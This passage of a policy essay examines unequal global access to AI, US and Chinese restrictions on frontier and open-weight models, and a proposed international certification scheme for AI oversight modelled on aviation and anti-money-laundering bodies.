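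Both measures have weaknesses. Microsoft has little data on phones that run other companies' software, and most Africans go online by phone, so its figures for Africa depend heavily on the adjustments. Anthropic counts only the use of its own product, and people who hide their location can distort a small country's score. Neither measures the quality of the models people use. Microsoft's figure counts a student who asks a free chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works with a leading model all day.

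### Rules compared with income, connections and language

American limits on the strongest models did not visibly reduce the number of people using AI. The US government shut off Fable 5 and held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, yet AI use in the Global South rose by 0.8 points that quarter. Most people probably kept using older or free models. The limits hurt developers and security teams, who barely show up in the usage figures.

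Microsoft's economists attribute the gap in AI use between the global North and South mainly to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity (The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026)). Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, against more than nine in ten in high-income countries. If two-thirds of working-age people in the South and 95 per cent in the North are online, then roughly 24 per cent of the South's internet users use AI, against 30 per cent of the North's. Counting only internet users therefore shrinks the gap from 12.6 points to about 6. This probably overstates how much internet access alone would narrow the gap, because people who are offline also tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling.

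Income explains much of the variation in Claude use between countries. Among middle-income countries, however, richer ones use Claude hardly more than poorer ones, so other factors must matter there, probably including language. Microsoft attributes faster growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 partly to models' improved ability in Asian languages, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. These countries did not become much richer or better connected in three months. Models that handled Chichewa better might have the same effect in Malawi, but companies have less reason to work on this because far fewer Chichewa speakers can pay.

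### Chinese open-weight models

People in countries that American companies don't serve, and developers who can't pay those companies, can often use a Chinese model instead. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has already downloaded. For most people, these developers' chat apps are easier to use, because they don't have to run the model on their own hardware.

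The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot as well as open weights. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 DeepSeek had about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, which the main American providers don't serve, and 11 to 14 per cent in several African countries, including Ethiopia, Uganda and Niger. American companies serve Uganda, so their absence can't explain DeepSeek's share there. The reason may be that its app is free and doesn't ask for a payment card. These are shares of AI users, who are few in these countries.

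Firms with plenty of alternatives choose these models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating with the House's select committee on China, found that American companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the leading American systems. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool use them for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. If a company that could afford Claude finds a Chinese model good enough for customer service, the model may also be good enough to answer farmers' questions, although its Chichewa would need to be tested separately.

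The quality gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed quickly. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judged that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or passed competitors abroad. The best American closed models still lead, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cut that lead further, according to analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). In cybersecurity, Chinese models have lagged by about five months. An American developer reported that by September, the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in the spring.

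Low prices may not last. The House committee reports that Chinese developers are running heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A small service in Malawi would probably be exempt, but the hosting company it buys from might not be.

China could also restrict access to its AI models. In mid-2026 its Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open-weight (The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*). Baker McKenzie's *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* predicts that under such a policy China would keep "good-enough" models open and hold back the best. Lower-income countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but Beijing would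 control their access to the newest Chinese models, as Washington does with American ones.

### How measures against China reach other users

The United States doesn't regulate a Malawian's use of a Chinese model, but it can slow the model's development. American chip controls mainly limit training, and open models need less computing power to run, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that in July the analyst Dylan Patel thought Chinese companies could rent chips abroad so easily that part of the restrictions was pointless. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad tries to stop these rentals.

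*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all rented access to chips. If releases slow from every six months to once a year, the latest version will be six months old on average instead of three. That delay matters little for a farm advice service, but it matters more for a programmer in Nairobi competing with Americans who get new models every few weeks. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap, but they face the same chip limits.

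The House committees also want to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. Their November report recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report has no legal force, and even a law based on it would not apply to a company in Kenya. But an American cloud company that stopped offering Kimi to federal contractors might find it simpler to drop the model for everyone, and its Kenyan customers would then need another host. American software companies might also replace the Chinese models in products they sell abroad with more expensive ones. The committees' plan to "build the American alternative" could offset these effects if it produces good open-weight models that foreigners may use.

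The report also calls for penalties on distillation (training one model on another's answers). It says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect those answers in bulk. American providers are likely to respond with stricter identity and payment checks, which will be hardest to pass for genuine users without a passport or an international card.

Governments that have signed trade agreements with the United States may face more direct pressure. The committees recommend setting rules with allies, and a later agreement could extend to AI models the kind of promise Indonesia made about network suppliers.

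### Wider access and the risk of misuse

The case for limits on open-weight models is strongest in cybersecurity. The US standards institute, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model so far. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. According to public reports that the House committee cites, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese-made AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

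South Korea has well-funded banks and many security specialists. A similar attack on a lower-income country's only large mobile-money company could stop people from buying food, and that country would have fewer people to repair the damage. Its citizens therefore have their own reasons to want developers to hold back the most dangerous abilities.

The risk that AI will help people break into computers doesn't justify refusing ordinary models to whole countries. An attacker can work from anywhere and disguise where a connection comes from, so blocking Malawi would protect almost nobody. People who use models for teaching, translation or farm advice don't need hacking ability, and a developer who tested for it before publishing could withhold the riskiest version without taking much from them. Open weights also let a university inspect a model or adapt it to a local language, which a hosted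 service may not permit.

The June 2026 order restricted access by nationality, so it treated a Malawian hospital's security team like a foreign attacker. Vetting each organisation, as Anthropic now does for Mythos 5.2, is better, provided that applicants from poor countries can pass. A national computer-emergency team in Lilongwe may lack the paperwork or contacts that an American bank has. Attackers can already download Zhipu's model while defenders wait for approval, so American officials and companies could help such teams qualify.

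## Using market access to spread AI safety rules

Checking applicants one by one controls who can use a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop a country from letting anyone train one. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed using trade to put pressure on such countries. An international body would certify countries that supervise their AI industry properly. Certified countries would refuse AI products from the others and could stop selling them chips. The pressure would resemble that of Europe's maize rules or American chip controls, except that many governments would write the conditions together.

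### How certification would work

Trager and colleagues call the body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would set minimum standards for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety, and would leave out military systems. In one version of the standards, each government would require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing a model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations
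- for companies that train models above a set size
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, because governments with leading AI developers would fear that international inspectors might learn and spread the developers' technical secrets.

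Members of the certification scheme would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also withhold chips, models and other AI goods from uncertified countries. In a stronger version, a country would have to write both restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually have to act together to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each would rather leave the work to others. Here the punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to avoid it. If one very large market left, though, others might follow.

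### A country that only uses AI

Malawi trains no large models and has no data centre of the size that would need a licence. It would go through these steps:

1. Parliament adopts the standards and names an authority to apply them.
2. The authority asks the IAIO to inspect Malawian companies on its behalf, which saves the cost of a specialist agency. The government still has to punish offenders. At first there would be almost nobody to inspect. A university with 64 H100 chips, running at an assumed 40 per cent of their top speed, would need 15 months to reach 10²⁴ operations.
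3. The IAIO examines the law and the authority, and certifies the country.
4. In the stronger version, Malawi also bans AI products from uncertified countries.

The first three steps would require Malawi to pass a law and use a few officials' time. The ban could be a much greater burden, because if China stayed outside the system, Malawians would have to give up Chinese models, which are often the cheapest they can get. The ban would also be very hard to enforce, because people can download a model without anything passing through customs.

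How much a country would lose by staying out depends on details that Trager and colleagues leave open. They include AI models and products among the exports that members could withhold. If that covered access over the internet, a farm-advice service in Malawi could lose its American model because parliament had not passed a law regulating a kind of data centre that the country doesn't have.

They also describe two versions of the import rule. Under the first, the AI used to develop a product only has to come from a certified country, so a Malawian tea company that plans its harvest with an American model could still export its tea. Under the second, the whole supply chain of an AI product has to be certified, so a Malawian app built on the same model could not be exported.

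### A country that hosts data centres

Thailand would have more to do and more to lose. It would have to license each large data centre and make the operator:

- account for all the advanced chips it buys
- protect customers' models against theft
- report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes
- refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects

A Bangkok operator with 256 H100s would be below the threshold. One with 2,048 would need a licence, and a customer who rented all of them could reach 10²⁴ operations in two weeks. The operator would therefore have to know what its customers were doing as well as who they were.

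The IAIO could inspect these data centres if Thailand lacked the staff. Trager and colleagues also consider letting leading states inspect foreign companies themselves as a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial and warn that it might make IAIO certification less valuable.

Thailand would hope to get chips more easily in return, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips, not sufficient. The United States could certify Thailand's oversight as sound and still require licences because it worried about Chinese customers. Thailand would then have taken on new duties and still need licences.

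### The argument and its premises

The case for making trade conditional on AI oversight has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. One country with lax rules can undo the care that others take.
3. The threat of losing trade is strong enough to change behaviour.
4. The rules fit the risk.
5. The countries that have to follow the rules had a say in them.

Certification achieves little if the harms don't cross borders or the threat of losing market access is weak. It could work and still be unfair if the rules are badly designed or a few countries impose them.

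### Harms that cross borders

Some harms do cross borders. The attackers who broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a tool that ran on a Chinese AI model. Trager and colleagues also point to AI-designed biological or chemical agents, which someone could release far from where they were made.

Many other harms stay within one country. If Kenyan hiring software scores women lower, it harms Kenyan applicants, and Kenyan law can deal with it. Trager and colleagues accept that societies have different values, so they want the common rules to start with public safety, where governments' interests overlap, and to expand once governments agree on more. But the argument for restricting market access would then be somewhat weaker, because a country that refuses Kenyan software over bias in Kenya is no longer protecting its own people.

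### Whether one lax country can undo the rest

Companies might move to a country with weak rules, and governments might weaken their rules to attract them. Because a trained model is a file, a copy stolen or published in one country can also reach every other country, and many more people could misuse it than could have built it.

This is a good reason to supervise countries that host large-scale training, but a poor reason to press countries that only use AI. Ten countries produced the 36 significant machine-learning systems in the 2022 data that Trager and colleagues use, and none of the ten was in Africa or Latin America. Licensing large data centres in Malawi would not stop an attacker, there or elsewhere, from using an open-weight model. Lax rules would do the most damage in a country with leading developers, such as the United States or China. Other countries would also find it hardest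 to stop trading with those countries.

The IAIO could therefore certify a country automatically until someone plans a large data centre there. A developer might try to exploit automatic certification, but moving thousands of chips and finding enough electricity takes time, and exporters would see the orders.

### Whether the threat is strong enough

Trager and colleagues model their proposal partly on aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses governments against ICAO standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. China and the EU have related policies. A government whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has good reason to meet the standards.

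The world had 41 airliner accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of this, since ICAO began its compulsory audits only in 1999. Aviation is also easier to police than AI. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but AI can enter a country over the internet or inside an ordinary product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

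Their other main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its "grey list" names countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them. The list doesn't forbid any transactions, but foreign banks may drop customers in a listed country to avoid the cost of extra checks, and investors may treat the listing as a warning.

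Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP. The study covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Because countries on the grey list often have other problems too, it used a statistical method to select the most relevant factors to control for from a long list that included growth, debt ratings and American interest rates.

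These are shares of a single quarter's GDP. A country that produces $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter, would lose about $380 million of inflows in a quarter. Residents of listed countries also sent less money abroad when the listing came, which offset part of the loss, and inflows tended to recover after the initial fall.

A newer Inter-American Development Bank paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimated a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $65 million to $130 million for the same country. Part of the method was to look for a sudden drop when the FATF published its decision, which helps to separate the effect of the list from problems banks already knew about. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows came back,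 perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Researchers disagree about whether the FATF's list has any general effect. One earlier study found that bank inflows fell by about 15 per cent, but the effect disappeared when other researchers included more countries. Banks also have detailed information about individual clients, so they may not need the list. Still, governments behave as though it matters. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

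Changing a law is easier than changing what people do. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that the FATF's assessments looked almost entirely at formal compliance and at whether countries appeared to have programmes in place. The FATF had not shown that following its standards reduced money laundering. It has since begun to assess 11 practical outcomes as well, and gives them more weight in the round of evaluations that started in late 2025. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results show financial pressure on governments, not a fall in crime.

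AI certification would probably have the same problem. Malawi could pass a model law within a year, but an auditor would have few cases from which to judge how well it worked, whereas aviation auditors at least have accident statistics.

### Whether the rules fit the risk

A rule with a threshold of 10²⁴ operations can quickly go out of date. A developer with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would reach it in 29 days. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.1 million, which a well-funded university could afford. The American Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set its threshold for models 100 times higher.

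Trager and colleagues offer the figure only as an example and say that regulators would have to adjust it. Regulators could have reason to raise it to spare small developers as computing becomes cheaper, or to lower it to catch dangerous models that need less computing because algorithms have improved. The IAIO might need to know the leading companies' methods to set the figure well, and those companies and their governments would be reluctant to share them.

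Countries' oversight is also hard to measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades it using public searches. For cross-border cooperation and enforcement, a country gets credit if its accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement or its government has signed a memorandum on AI with another country. For rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, a country can get the top grades only if its regulators have taken action. A country where few people use agents may have had no reason to act, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that it endangers anyone.

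Lower-income countries may also weigh risks differently, as India could reasonably have done with the RotaShield vaccine. That argument is weaker for AI risks that cross borders, because RotaShield's side effects would have harmed only the children who also stood to benefit, while a dangerous model released in India could harm people who had no part in India's decision. The argument is much stronger for ordinary models used in schools and clinics, which the common rules should not cover.

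### Whether those bound had a say

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries created the FATF. Brazil, India and South Africa joined later, but most countries on the grey list are still from poorer regions. When the FATF added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands, 12 of the listed countries were in Africa and only three were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association says several African countries have spent an average of three years on the list. Burkina Faso was on it from February 2021 to October 2025.

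Listing a country also harms others there. Just Security reports that donors may ask local charities for staff biographies and lists of beneficiaries, or refuse new partners. It also reports that banks close accounts and block transfers because they fear sanctions. An AI company might likewise find it cheaper to stop serving an uncertified country than to check each customer there. In 2024, about 35 years after it was founded, the FATF changed its process to give smaller economies some protection and to look harder at larger ones.

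Trager and colleagues want countries without leading AI companies to have seats on the IAIO's board. But they think powerful states may not join unless they get more influence, for example through votes weighted by GDP or seats reserved for the most advanced countries, as at the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest that a small group could start the system and admit others later. That would be faster, but countries that joined later would be accepting rules that others had written. Two of the 12 co-authors worked at Microsoft, which the rules would cover.

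They also name Gavi as a well-functioning partnership of governments, companies and charities. But while the United States was withholding money, Gavi promised to try to replace its vaccines that contain thimerosal, so a seat on the board may not be enough. A country that makes most of the world's AI chips, or controls their sale, could put the same kind of pressure on the IAIO.

### Who writes the rules now

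No body like the IAIO exists, and many governments have little part in the discussions that might lead to one. UN Geneva (2025), summarising a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, says that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are missing from these discussions. The count seems to come from a UN advisory body, which in 2024 looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including G7 and summit statements, so a country can be among the 118 and still vote on AI in the UN General Assembly. Even so, UNCTAD (2025) says that developed countries direct the international initiatives.

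In August 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to widen participation by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, which is planned to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. But the panel may not prescribe policy, and neither body can certify a country or restrict its trade.

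India hosted the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in a lower-income country. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. Access to AI was much more prominent there than at the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, which concentrated on safety.

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose governments' cooperation matters most, also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The reported agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. If the two countries agreed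 on common standards, most others would have little choice but to follow them, whether or not they had been consulted.

Companies may act sooner. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested measuring models by perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

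An agreement among developers would place no duties on Malawi and would control the risk where it arises. But Malawians would have no vote on the limits, even though the limits would affect how soon they got better models. Developers outside the agreement could also ignore the limits.

### Benefits in exchange for compliance

Most lower-income countries would gain little from policing frontier AI at home, so supporters of common rules would offer them something in return. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO or a separate organisation share safe AI technology with these countries and help them build regulators. The ICAO has given this kind of help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore offered courses. The ICAO later announced that Kyrgyzstan had resolved a significant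 safety concern.

Other offers concern hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses chips with built-in verification, which could, for instance, reveal where they are being used. It suggests building acceptance by having development banks or special funds pay for the chips in public health systems, schools and farm-advice services. The paper identifies adoption as the main obstacle, because leading AI countries may refuse such controls in their own chips. If they did, a clinic in Malawi might still welcome the computing power, but poor countries would be accepting monitoring that rich ones had rejected.

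UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* proposes an AI centre and network, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre, to coordinate technical help and technology transfer for developing countries. Countries would not need a safety certificate to get this help with building AI.

These AI offers are still proposals, and nobody certifies countries yet, so no country has received chips or models for being certified. The closest existing examples are discouraging. The United States included Malaysia and Indonesia in its five-country licence requirement, even though Malaysia had introduced its own export permits for American AI chips and Indonesia had agreed to align with American controls in its unratified trade deal.

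Some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and governments with leading AI companies would fear that sharing technology could leak AI secrets in the same way. But many benefits would reveal no secrets, such as paid access to ordinary models or a decision on a chip licence within 90 days. WHO's collaborative procedure already holds drug regulators to a 90-day limit. If the same agreement set out both a country's duties and the benefits it would receive for meeting them, the country could at least suspend the duties if the benefits did not arrive.
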